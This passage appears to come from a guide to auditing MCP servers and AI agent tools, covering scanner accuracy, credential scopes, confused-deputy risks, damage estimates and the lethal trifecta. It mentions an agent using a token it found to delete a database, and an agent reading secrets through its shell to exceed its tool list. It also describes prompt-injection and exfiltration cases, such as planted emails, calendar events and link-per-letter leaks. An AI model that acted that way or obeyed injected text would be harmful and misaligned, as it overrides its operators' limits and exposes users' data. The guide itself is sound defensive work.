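Two of the researchers checked the software by labelling 400 pairs by hand, 200 that it had classified as consistent and 200 as inconsistent. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. Shi and colleagues report, based on these counts, that the software finds 97.5% of mismatches. That figure depends on the even split, but in the full data the software classified far more pairs as consistent than inconsistent.

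If the same error rates hold across the full data, about 76 (4%) of the 1,907 tools judged inconsistent are false alarms, and about 378 (2.5%) of the 15,123 judged consistent are misses. That gives about 2,209 real mismatches (1,907 − 76 + 378), or 13% of the usable pairs, of which the software found about 83%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five observed misses, but it suggests that 11.2% is more likely too low than too high.

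The mismatches were also concentrated, with 60% of them on the 8.3% of servers that had three or more. If an auditor finds one false description, the code of every other tool on that server is worth reading.

### Inferring risk from descriptions alone

An auditor sometimes has only a tool's description, because the server is remote and its owner doesn't publish the code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vulnerabilities can be found in that situation. Its software, MCPSEC, looks for tools that could let an outsider's text reach the model and act as a prompt injection.

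A language model (GPT-5.4) uses the names, descriptions and argument schemas to guess where each tool gets its data and what path the data takes. Ordinary code checks that the guessed paths are complete. The model then judges whether an outsider could control the source, whether the text would arrive intact, whether the output has room for instructions, and whether anything filters it. If a path looks dangerous, the model writes an attack scenario for a person to check.

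The researchers ran MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers, and it flagged 143. Working only from the descriptions, human reviewers found 85.3% of the attack scenarios plausible. After reading the source code, they rated 73.4% plausible, 2.1% partly plausible and 24.5% implausible. Most of the cases that failed did so because the tool returned an identifier, a count or a status code where the model had predicted free text, rather than because someone had built a defence.

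Next, the reviewers ran the tools with harmless inputs. For 104 of the 143, outside content reached the output in a form that could carry an injection. In a separate test, they built working attacks where it was safe and confirmed that 95 tools were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them.

That last result is weaker than it looks because MCPSEC flagged 81% of all the tools, and a program that flagged every tool would have found all 95. The study gives no false-positive rate because the 82 unconfirmed tools included some that the researchers couldn't safely attack and so couldn't call harmless. MCPSEC also relies on descriptions being truthful, so it would miss a tool that secretly does something other than what its description says.

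Descriptions can still point an auditor to risks that are easy to overlook. MCPSEC flagged a Slack tool that updates a user group, because the tool may return the group's existing description, which somebody else could have written. An auditor thinking only about what the tool changes might miss this. The source code supported the finding, but the researchers couldn't test it without a paid Slack workspace.

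### Scanning the code and running the server

An auditor who has the server's code can examine it automatically with mcp-sec-audit, an open-source program from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026).

The static part searches Python files and tool definitions for words and patterns from a rulebook, without running the code. For example, `subprocess.run` indicates that the server can execute commands, and `open(..., 'w')` that it can write files. Each match counts towards a capability, such as "file_write", and the program adds up the weighted capabilities to get a risk score. It also suggests restrictions, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

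The dynamic part runs the server in a Docker container, which separates it from the rest of the machine. A test program connects as a host would and calls the tools with hostile arguments, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. A monitor uses eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel, to record the server's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. The monitor works at the level of the operating system, so the server can be written in any programming language.

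Huang and colleagues tested both parts on nine servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable. The static part detected risky capabilities on both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it can't yet analyze JavaScript. The dynamic part detected them on all nine.

Nine servers are a very small sample, and none of them was harmless, so the evaluation can't show how often the program raises a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name, so the monitor may partly have been recording what any JavaScript server does when it starts.

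The static part detected something in 367 of the 491 samples (74.7%) in MCPTox, a collection of poisoned tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues also report a rate of 100% "when capability indicators are present", but this excludes the program's misses, the 124 samples in which it found no indicators. The 74.7% rate is the relevant one for an auditor who doesn't know in advance which tools contain indicators, though it too comes from descriptions written for attacks.

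Other evidence suggests that scanners are unreliable. A rule-based extractor that Yao and colleagues built for their own study missed 83% of the destructive tools in the repositories they checked. Afsar cites a larger study of MCP security scanners in which people confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts. A scanner can help an auditor decide which code to read first, but a clean result doesn't justify marking a tool as read-only.

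Testing a server by running it has limits too. The monitor records only what the test calls trigger, and a harmful action may depend on a particular argument or date. Even when a harmful action is triggered, it may look normal. An email tool has to contact a mail service, for example, so its connections might not reveal an extra hidden recipient. The dynamic part of mcp-sec-audit needs a container with special privileges, so it is safer to run it on a disposable machine that holds no real credentials.

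### Which evidence to believe

When sources disagree about a tool, the auditor needs a rule for choosing between them. The following order puts the strongest evidence first:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced permission | The most that any call can do, whatever the code contains | The restriction may be faulty, or another credential may be in reach |
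| Observed behaviour | At least what the tool did in the test | Other arguments may have other effects |
| Source code | What each branch of the program could do | The running version may be different |
| Description | What the author meant the tool to do | It may be vague, outdated or false |
| Annotation | The author's answers to four yes-or-no questions | It may be missing, or copied from a template |

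Permission comes first because it still holds if the author is dishonest or the model is deceived. But a credential restricts only what the server can do at the service that accepts it, so for a local server the auditor also needs to check the sandbox and the firewall.

The order of the next two, observed behaviour and source code, is debatable. Observed behaviour ranks higher because a test uses the version that is running. If a test call deletes a record, the tool is not harmless, whatever the code appears to do. But if ten test calls delete nothing and the code contains a case that deletes records, the auditor should go by the code. Evidence lower in the table can always make a mark more severe, but it can make a mark milder only if no evidence above it contradicts it.

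Suppose the courier's server gives the shop a tool named `get_label`, annotated as read-only and described as "Returns the shipping label for an order". The courier doesn't publish the code, so the auditor calls the tool on a test order and finds that it buys non-refundable postage if no label exists yet. The tool is therefore irreversible, and its description was true but incomplete. If the shop replaced the credential with one that can only read existing labels, the same call would fail for an order that has no label. The tool could then be marked read, as long as the courier counts as inside the system.

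Often the auditor can't see a tool's code or test it safely, and has only a description and perhaps an annotation. Under the rule for marks, a tool whose effects nobody knows is marked irreversible. An operator who finds that too strict can narrow the tool's credential, which gives the auditor better evidence and reduces what the tool can do.

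## Whose credentials does each tool use, and what do they permit?

A tool on an MCP server often depends on two credentials. The host may need one to call the server, and the server needs another to call the service behind it, such as GitHub or a payment provider. The second credential matters most to an audit because it limits what a call can do in that service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login between host and server optional, and Errico and colleagues cite a search that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without one. Anyone who finds such a server can call its tools, which run with whatever credential the server holds.

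Even when a user logs in to a server, the server may not pass the user's identity on to the service behind it. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens meant for that server, so a user's token for the server shouldn't also work at GitHub. In November 2025, peteski22 complained that the protocol's June version had no standard way for a server to log in to the service behind it, although the security guidance forbade passing the user's token along. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request for a standard way for servers to act on a user's behalf at that service was still open in May 2026, and companies were improvising. The simplest workaround is for the server to use a single powerful account shared by all users.

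### Six kinds of credential

The table lists the kinds of credential an auditor is likely to find. OAuth, in the first row, is a standard that lets users give a program limited access without sharing their password.

| Credential | Name in the service's log | When the person leaves | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated OAuth token | The user, often with the application's name | It stops working once the service closes the user's account | The user or an administrator withdraws the application's access |
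| Personal access token | The developer who created it | It stops working once the developer loses access | The developer or an administrator deletes it |
| Shared API key | The whole company account | It keeps working, and the person may still have a copy | Somebody replaces it in every program that uses it |
| Service account | The service account | It keeps working, perhaps with no owner | An administrator disables the account or replaces its key |
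| The agent's own identity | The agent | It keeps working, but needs a new owner | An administrator disables that identity |
| Access inherited from a machine or browser | Whoever logged in there | It lasts until the service ends the session | The person or an administrator ends the session at the service |

These arrangements are typical, but services differ. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says that a token becomes inactive when its creator loses access to the resource. This protects the company from a former employee, but the late-orders agent would also stop working the day its developer left. For long-lived connections, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to an application.

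A shared key, by contrast, keeps working no matter who leaves, and replacing it can break programs that nobody remembered were using it. Microsoft warns that agents that share a secret can't be held separately accountable, and that revoking the secret is slow and often incomplete.

Revoking a credential can also have side effects. If a developer used a personal token to create a deploy key, which lets a machine fetch code from a repository, deleting the token deletes the deploy key too. Revocation also isn't immediate. Parkinson and colleagues point out that systems may cache a token and that requests already in progress will finish. If a service takes five minutes to stop accepting a token, an agent that makes one call a second can make another 300 calls.

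A delegated token's scope may grow while the agent works. If a user logs in to GitHub's hosted MCP server through OAuth, the server requests more scopes when tools need them, as GitHub announced in January 2026. The audit record should therefore include the date someone last checked the scope.

### What to record about each credential

Several tools often share one credential, so it is easier to keep a second table with one row per credential and refer to it from the audit record. This table needs seven fields, which are shown as rows in the example below. The example is filled in for Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant, which has to summarize the open issues of one repository. The entries from "Lifetime" down are invented.

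| Field | Classic token with `repo` scope | Fine-grained token for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user | The user |
| Operations | Reading and writing code, issues, pull requests and more | Reading issues |
| Resources | Every repository the user can access | One private repository, plus GitHub's public ones |
| Lifetime | No expiry date | 30 days |
| Place of storage | A `.env` file on the user's laptop | The same file |
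| Other users of the secret | The user's backup script | None |
| Can the agent read the secret? | Yes, through its shell | Yes, through its shell |

A personal token permits only what both its scope and its owner's access allow. In GitHub's example, a token with an administrator's scope for an organization gives no administrative access unless the token's owner is also an owner of the organization. A classic token works on every repository its owner can access, so if the owner later joins a confidential project, the assistant gains access to it without anybody editing the token.

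The assistant needs two tools, `list_issues` to find the open issues and `issue_read` to get their text and comments. GitHub's README lists `repo` as the required scope for both, although neither can change anything. An operator who uses a classic token must therefore grant a scope that also permits writing, which gives the assistant 16 tools that can write.

With a fine-grained token, the user selects one repository and sets the permission for issues to "read". GitHub's API then rejects any attempt to write, or to open the user's other private repositories. Like all fine-grained tokens, this one can still read every public repository on GitHub. That doesn't expose private data, but the agent may come across text written by strangers.

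The fine-grained token doesn't shorten the list of tools, so the operator should shorten it separately. The local server has a `--tools` option that loads only the tools it names. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced the `X-MCP-Tools` header, which does the same. The model then won't call tools whose requests the API would refuse.

A narrow token is somewhat less convenient. As Parkinson and colleagues note, the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that might involve another repository. If the user widens the token each time, it will eventually permit as much as the classic token. The README recommends separate tokens for different projects, but GitHub limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens. A GitHub App avoids that limit by issuing tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

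Some jobs still require a classic token. Fine-grained tokens can't yet contribute to a public repository where the user isn't a member, access several organizations at once, or use GitHub's package storage. For these jobs, an operator could create a separate GitHub account with access only to the necessary repositories. The token's scope *S* would still be broad, but *A* would be small.

### When the agent can read the secret

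If the agent can only call a tool, the tool's code narrows the credential. If the agent can read the secret, the credential's whole scope counts. Let *C* be the operations that the credential permits, and *T* the operations that the tools' code can request with it. The agent's authority through that credential is

- *C* ∩ *T*, if the agent can only call the tools
- *C*, if the agent can read the secret.

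The classic token permits the operations of at least 30 tools outside GitHub's default toolsets, including starting workflows and deleting discussion comments. An assistant with a shell could read the token and send those requests itself, even if the operator has cut its list to two tools. PocketOS's agent did much the same with the token it found. The fine-grained token would let the assistant do little beyond reading issues.

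To fill in the last field, the auditor has to check more than settings files. Under MCP's authorization rules, a server on the user's machine takes its credentials from the environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to each program. A shell under the same account can often read those values. Secrets can also leak through a tool's output, such as an error message that includes the request header. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may expose secrets while debugging.

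Sometimes the agent can use the token's whole scope without seeing the token. Suppose a server offers a tool, `api_request(method, path)`, that attaches the token to any request the model composes. *T* then includes everything in *C*, so the auditor should treat the token as if the agent could read it.

The rule also depends on the server's code doing only what it appears to do. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile, because a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. If an outside company runs the server, the auditor should list that company among the credential's users.

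### The confused deputy

When many people make requests through one powerful account, some may get things they have no right to. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler stored usage statistics in a system directory named SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

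Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's. The compiler had no way to indicate which one a request relied on.

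The shop's support agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its `get_order(order_id)` tool runs under a service account that can read every order. A customer logs in and asks about order 5512, which belongs to someone else. The database checks only the service account's permissions, so it returns the other person's address. The model has done what the customer asked, without any prompt injection or stolen key.

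Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to choose which authority to use for each request. That worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. Users can pass the compiler only capabilities they already hold, so typing the name of the billing file would have no effect.

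The shop can get a similar benefit by replacing `get_order` with `get_my_orders()`, which takes no arguments. The server gets the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change, and retrieves only that customer's orders. But the service account can still read everything, so a bug in the server could expose other customers' data. Errico and colleagues cite a bug in Asana's MCP server that exposed data across customers' instances. It is safer if the database also receives the customer's identity and blocks access to anyone else's orders.

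An auditor can test for the problem with two customer accounts, by logging in as one and asking for the other's order. A request with no login is also worth testing. In January 2026, GitHub announced a mode that lets a company run one copy of GitHub's MCP server for many users, each sending their own token. If a request has no token, the server uses one from its own settings. A failed login could then give somebody the access of whoever created that fallback token.

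### Acting for the user or as the agent

An agent that uses a user's credentials can do no more than that user, and the service can apply the permissions it already has for that person. But most users have far more access than any one task requires. The log may not show whether the user or the agent made a change, and the agent stops working when the user leaves the organization.

Delegation doesn't protect users from prompt injection. In the reported GitHub attack, the agent used its user's own token to publish that user's private code. GitHub had no way to detect that the instruction came from a stranger.

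If the agent has its own identity, the operator can limit its access to what its job needs, find its actions in the log, and disable it without locking out a person. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for every agent, with a named owner and a documented purpose. Somebody has to create and maintain that identity. The late-orders agent's developer avoided this work because it would have taken several days. If the agent serves many people, its identity needs enough access for all of them, and the confused deputy problem returns.

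The operator can combine the two arrangements by permitting a call only if both the user and the agent have permission. If a clerk may issue refunds of up to $1,000 and the agent up to $200, the clerk can refund up to $200 through the agent. A trainee who may not issue refunds can't refund anything through it. Something outside the model has to check both permissions. If the payment provider can't check them, the server has to, and its credential will still permit more than the clerk or the trainee should be allowed to do.

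The agent's own identity is usually the better choice for a scheduled job with no user present, while a narrow delegated token is usually better for work on one person's mail or files. Microsoft reports that teams often fail to establish which of the two an agent uses, and that investigations stall as a result. It recommends logging the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time, and the user it acted for, if any. Each entry should also include an identifier that links the agent's request to the tool call and to the service's own log.

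### A separate role for each tool

An operator can go further and give each tool its own identity. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, do this in a system for investigating break-ins on AWS. The system includes a decoy, a storage bucket of fake files with names that suggest passwords and financial records. No legitimate program has a reason to open it, so when somebody does, an LLM agent investigates with four tools:

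| Tool | What it does | Permissions of its role |
|---|---|---|
| `cloudtrail_history` | Looks up past activity in the account | `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` |
| `identity_context` | Finds the lasting account behind a credential | `iam:GetUser`, `iam:GetRole`, `sts:GetCallerIdentity` |
| `s3_security_context` | Reads a bucket's security settings | `s3:GetBucketPolicy`, `s3:GetBucketPublicAccessBlock`, `s3:GetBucketVersioning` |
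| `attack_graph` | Draws a diagram of the incident | None, since it runs locally |

Each tool runs under a role with only the permissions in its row. The separation is useful because an intruder can plant instructions in file names, which appear in the logs that the agent reads. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge that their prototype has no defence against such instructions. An agent that followed them could write a misleading report, but it couldn't use these tools to delete a bucket, because no role permits it.

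This table is a good model for an audit, but it lists operations without resources, so it doesn't show whether `s3:GetBucketPolicy` covers only the decoy or every bucket in the account. Manivannan and Alharthi say that `s3_security_context` returns a bucket's object-lock setting, which can prevent deletion, but none of the tool's three permissions covers that setting. Either that part of the tool fails, or the role has a permission that the table leaves out. The ten scenarios in their evaluation tested how well the agent reconstructed an intrusion, not whether the roles block forbidden calls.

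### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

Access logs can help the auditor find permissions that an agent doesn't need. The auditor compares the operations that the credential permits on each resource with those the agent performed during some period. Permissions that the agent didn't use are candidates for removal. If the agent performed an operation that isn't on the list of permitted ones, it used another credential or the list is wrong.

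The auditor first has to separate the agent's calls from everyone else's. The late-orders agent uses its developer's token, so the database log mixes her edits with the agent's, which can make a permission the agent doesn't need look necessary. Comparing the log's times with the host's own record of tool calls should separate most of them. Temporary credentials can also make a single agent's calls appear under many identifiers because, as Manivannan and Alharthi explain, AWS's activity log attributes each action to the credential that performed it.

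Suppose the auditor has sorted this out and counts the late-orders agent's calls over 90 days:

| Permission | Uses | What the agent's owner explains |
|---|---|---|
| Post in the warehouse channel | 90 | This is the morning list |
| Read private channels | 0 | No task needs it |
| Edit any field of an order | 14 | All 14 edits corrected a postcode |
| Look up a return with the old courier | 0 | Most returns come in January |

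The log shows no use of the agent's access to private channels, so the shop can remove it. The agent does use its permission to edit orders, but permission to edit only addresses would be enough. The log also shows no use of the returns lookup, but the shop will need it after Christmas.

A short log is weak evidence that a permission is unnecessary. If a job needs a permission at random times, on average *k* times a year, the probability of seeing no use in *w* years is e^(−*kw*). For a permission needed once a year, that is about 78% over 90 days and 37% over a year. The operator might remove such a permission and grant it temporarily when needed. Parkinson and colleagues would have the system propose unused permissions for removal and let the owner decide.

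An agent can use a permission frequently without needing it. In ToolPrivBench, agents often chose a powerful tool when a narrower one would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues add that even a permission an agent regularly needs may be too dangerous for it to hold all the time.

A count of zero can also mean that the service didn't record the calls. Manivannan and Alharthi's system depends on the AWS account logging each request to read or delete a stored file. Without that logging, no file reads would appear, however many there were. Before relying on a zero, the auditor should make a harmless test call and check that it appears in the log.

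## What is the most that one call can cost or destroy?

A credential's scope shows which operations a call can perform. The damage column of the audit record puts an amount of money on the worst of them. For a tool *t*, the maximum damage per call is

*D*(*t*) = max over *a* in *A*(*t*) of [spend + restoration + unrecoverable loss + harm to others],

where *A*(*t*) is the set of arguments that the tool's schema, its credential and the service's own limits jointly allow. The refund tool's schema, for example, accepts any number as an amount, but the payment provider refuses anything above the original charge. A schema narrows *A*(*t*) only if the server rejects calls that break it, so the auditor should try one. A thief who has the key can skip the schema altogether, and the auditor should work out a second figure from the credential and the service's limits alone.

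### Four kinds of loss

The last column of this table covers one call by the late-orders agent, in which `run_sql` deletes the orders table. The amounts are invented.

| Part | What it covers | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | Money that the call pays out or commits | Price lists, quotas, transaction limits | $0 |
| Restoration | Work and fees for undoing what somebody can undo | A timed restore test, hourly wages | $1,200 |
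| Unrecoverable loss | What nobody can bring back | The age of the last usable backup, the value of records made since | $4,500 |
| Harm to others | Losses that fall on customers or strangers | The number of records or recipients, times the cost to each | $1,200 |

If a call deletes the table, two engineers need six hours each to restore it, at $100 an hour. The shop backs up every night, so a deletion just before the next backup loses a full day's orders, 300 in all, each worth $15 in profit. Each of those 300 customers then pays about $4 more to buy the item elsewhere. The total is about $6,900. The auditor adds up the same losses for the other calls that the login permits and records the highest total.

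The auditor should add up the losses for each call, then take the highest total. Adding the highest spend of one call to the highest restoration cost of another would give a figure that no single call can reach. The auditor should also count each loss only once. If the shop compensates its customers, that money moves from the last row to the first three, and counting it in both places would inflate the total.

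Zhai and colleagues distinguish the costs in the restoration term by type of action. Undoing an action costs nothing if it changed nothing, and usually little if it has an exact inverse. If the agent can only compensate for the action, some cost is unavoidable once the action has happened. If the agent can't compensate for it, no payment restores the earlier state, and the loss belongs in the third row.

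The audit should use the maximum age a backup can reach, rather than its age on the day of the audit, and should count only backups that somebody has restored. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old, so it would have needed a much larger worst-case figure than a company with nightly backups.

### Repeated calls

An agent that makes one bad call may make it again. The exposure is the most that repeated calls can cost before somebody intervenes:

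*E* = min(*C*, *r* × *T* × *D*),

where *r* is the number of calls per hour, *T* is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, and *C* is any enforced cap on the total.

The courier's `get_label` tool buys non-refundable postage. Suppose a label costs up to $30, the courier accepts four requests a minute, and nobody checks the agent from 18:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday. In those 63 hours the agent could make 15,120 calls and spend up to $453,600. If the shop pays from a prepaid balance of $2,000, it can lose only that amount. But if the balance tops itself up from the company's card, it no longer limits the loss, and the auditor has to look for the card's limit.

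For *r*, the auditor needs a rate limit that software enforces, because an agent can exceed its usual pace. Retries count as calls, since a payment can be sent twice if its confirmation is lost. *T* is the longest period when nobody is watching. An alert that emails the finance team may shorten *T*, but it doesn't cap spending, which continues until somebody acts on the email.

An automatic shut-off can also act too late to keep losses within a limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* simulates a fleet of purchasing agents with a circuit breaker that stops every agent once the observed loss reaches the company's limit. The loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when it was observed instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when the loss figures arrived 50 time steps late in a 1,000-step run.

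The formula assumes that losses add up, so it can overestimate or underestimate the total. Deleting the same table twice does no more damage than deleting it once. Deleting the first two of three backup copies does almost no damage, but deleting the third may end the business. Where calls interact like this, it is safer to estimate the loss from the whole sequence than to multiply.

### A machine that runs until somebody stops it

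Some calls cost almost nothing at first but keep costing money afterwards. Suppose a tool named `start_machine(type, count)` rents computers from AWS, and the account's quota allows eight of the type p5.48xlarge. Each contains eight Nvidia H100 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* (2026) gives an on-demand price of $55.04 an hour for one AWS region on 20 April 2026, and DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* gives the same price for another region. Holori and DoiT are outside companies that track AWS's prices, so an auditor should check the figure against the account's own bill.

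On-demand machines need no commitment, and AWS bills them by the hour or second with a minimum of 60 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. The cost of the call therefore depends on when somebody stops the machines:

| Stopped after | One machine | Eight machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.92 | $7.34 |
| 1 hour | $55 | $440 |
| A weekend (63 hours) | $3,468 | $27,740 |
| A month (730 hours) | $40,179 | $321,434 |

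Stopping the agent doesn't stop the machines, so the spend depends on how long it takes somebody to find and stop them. If staff check for unknown machines at the start and end of every working day, the maximum spend is in the weekend row. If nobody checks until the monthly invoice arrives, it is in the last row.

Multiplying by the number of calls overstates this kind of cost. If the agent started one machine an hour for 63 hours, with no quota, the exposure formula would give 63 × $3,468, or about $218,000. The actual bill would be about half that, because the later machines would run for less time. With the quota of eight, the bill can't exceed the $27,740 in the table, so the quota sets *C* here.

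AWS charges the whole fee for a Capacity Blocks reservation when the customer schedules it. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a unit of 72 Nvidia chips at $761.904 an hour, in a table that AWS was due to revise in October 2026. A call that reserves one unit for a day therefore costs $18,286 at once, and noticing it early doesn't reduce the charge.

Each recorded price also needs a date. AWS cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by 44% from June 2025 (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). If AWS has not changed the price since, an audit from May 2025 would show about $98 an hour.

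### Harm that money doesn't measure

Only harm that has a price, such as a fine or a customer's replacement purchase, belongs in the formula. If a tool can publish 40,000 customers' home addresses, a shop that valued each address at $5 and recorded $200,000 would be choosing the price of a harm that falls on other people. Paying them wouldn't make the addresses private again, and the disclosure might be far worse for someone hiding from a violent former partner than for most customers.

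The auditor can record such harm in a severity class next to the dollar figure, together with the number of people affected. One workable scale has four classes:

| Class | Harm beyond money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| 1 | Minor and temporary | Customers get a confusing message |
| 2 | Serious or lasting | Strangers learn customers' addresses or medical details |
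| 3 | Possible death or serious injury | A drone flies into a crowd |

The tool that can publish addresses would get an entry such as "$6,000; class 2, 40,000 people", where $6,000 is the cost of notifying the customers. A small dollar figure doesn't offset a high class. Otherwise, a tool that can hurt somebody but lose little money would look safer than one that can only waste a lot of money.

*The Irreversibility Budget* similarly lets the charge for an action be a list of separate amounts for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure. Its experiments used only money, though, so they don't show how a company would set limits on the other three.

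### Tools recorded as unbounded

If nobody can name an enforced limit on a tool's damage, the auditor records "unbounded". The loss would still be finite, but nobody knows how large it could be. The most common example is a shell with broad credentials, because *A*(*t*) includes every program the agent could write, and each credential adds all the calls of another service.

An auditor can often find a lower bound on *D*. The coding agent on the developer's laptop can use her cloud account. If that account has the quota above and nobody checks it before the monthly invoice, *D* is at least $321,434, not counting the backups the agent can delete. The auditor shouldn't record that figure as the maximum, because the next file the agent opens may contain a stronger credential. A guess such as "$1 million" is no better, because a colleague who reads it later will take it for a limit.

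An unbounded entry needs a short description instead of a single number. It should state the worst loss found so far, the credentials in reach, the missing limit, and the person who could impose that limit. For the laptop, the entry might read, "At least $321,434. Database token and cloud account in reach. No spending limit on the cloud account. Owner: head of engineering."

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) endorses advice to run unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, with monitoring, restricted network access, and no access to home directories, SSH keys (which log in to other machines) or cloud credentials. He also suggests, in a post in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

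Such limits can let the entry be a dollar amount. If the shell runs in a disposable container and its only credential can spend at most $500 on a test account, *D* is $500 plus the cost of rebuilding the container. But a spending limit doesn't prevent disclosure, so if the container holds private code and can reach the internet, the entry still needs a severity class.

### Combinations of tools

Estimating damage one tool at a time can miss what several tools make possible together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent through prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison's example is an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them.

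The tools can come from different servers. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The calendar tool delivered the event's instruction to the agent, and the code tool could send data out. The maintainers conclude that the risk is a property of the session (one continuous run of the agent with the same accumulated text), and that any agent with an unrestrained shell could leak data after a single injected instruction.

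#### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction can also make an agent delete files or buy things. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers those cases with three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. Programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted by Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

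Meta applies its rule to an imaginary email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding the inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running the agent in a test environment with no real mail. The developer can also restrict C by allowing new messages only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with A and C but not B can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it change something. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is sound, but it makes the rule depend heavily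 on what the auditor counts as B. For example, a tool that redirects parcels has B even if it reads no private data, because live shipments are a sensitive system.

#### Checking a tool list

An auditor can check for such combinations by adding three columns to the inventory. For four of the late-orders agent's tools, they might look like this:

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive data or system | C: change or outward channel |
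|---|---|---|---|
| Late-orders query | Yes, customers' notes | Yes, names and addresses | No |
| Tracking lookup | Yes, free text from the courier | No | Yes, it contacts the courier |
| Post in the warehouse channel | No | No | Yes |
| Redirect a parcel | No | Yes, live shipments | Yes |

The agent breaks the rule if every column contains at least one "yes". Checking the columns avoids having to test every group of three tools, of which an agent with 40 tools has 9,880. The columns also show which property is easiest to remove. The morning list doesn't need customers' notes, so the developer could leave them out of the query. If she also reduced the courier's reply to a fixed set of status codes, column A would contain no "yes" for these four tools. She would also have to remove `run_sql`, because it can read the notes anyway.

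Column C is the easiest to get wrong. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image or by offering its user a link to click. His 2026 collection describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The message looked internal, but opening it could load images from an outside site and so send data to an attacker. In another case, Claude's web-fetching tool could open only links that came from the user, a search or an earlier page. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter, and the agent spelled out its user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetches.

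The columns have to cover the whole session, because the agent still has what it read earlier in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep each property attached to a session even after the access that introduced it ends, and apply it to sub-agents too. In their worked example, a prompt-injected agent reads private code and loses that access, but the issuer that controls its credentials still blocks it when it later tries to open a public pull request.

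Parkinson and colleagues' version is stricter than Meta's, which lets an agent browse the internet first and then open internal systems once it can no longer send data out. Parkinson and colleagues wouldn't allow this, because they also treat the outward channel as still present after the agent has lost it. That seems unnecessary, since an agent can't send data through a channel it no longer has.

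An agent can pass the check and still make ordinary mistakes, and Meta lists agent errors and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't address. Even an agent that had never read untrusted text could have deleted PocketOS's database.

### Do worst cases mislead?

*D* ignores probability. Suppose one tool makes a $40 mistake once in 100 calls, and another destroys $400,000 of data once in a million calls. The expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $0.40 per call for both, but an operator who looked only at the maximum would spend all their effort on the second tool. Frequent small losses can also add up to more than the most a single call can lose. A refund agent that wastes $30 a day loses $10,950 a year, even if no single call could lose more than $4,800.

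But a company that can't survive losing $400,000 shouldn't treat the two tools alike. The estimate of one in a million is also very hard to support. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, an operator would need about 3 million calls without a failure. At 500 calls a day, that takes 16 years, during which the model will have changed many times.

Estimates are weaker still when somebody is attacking. According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

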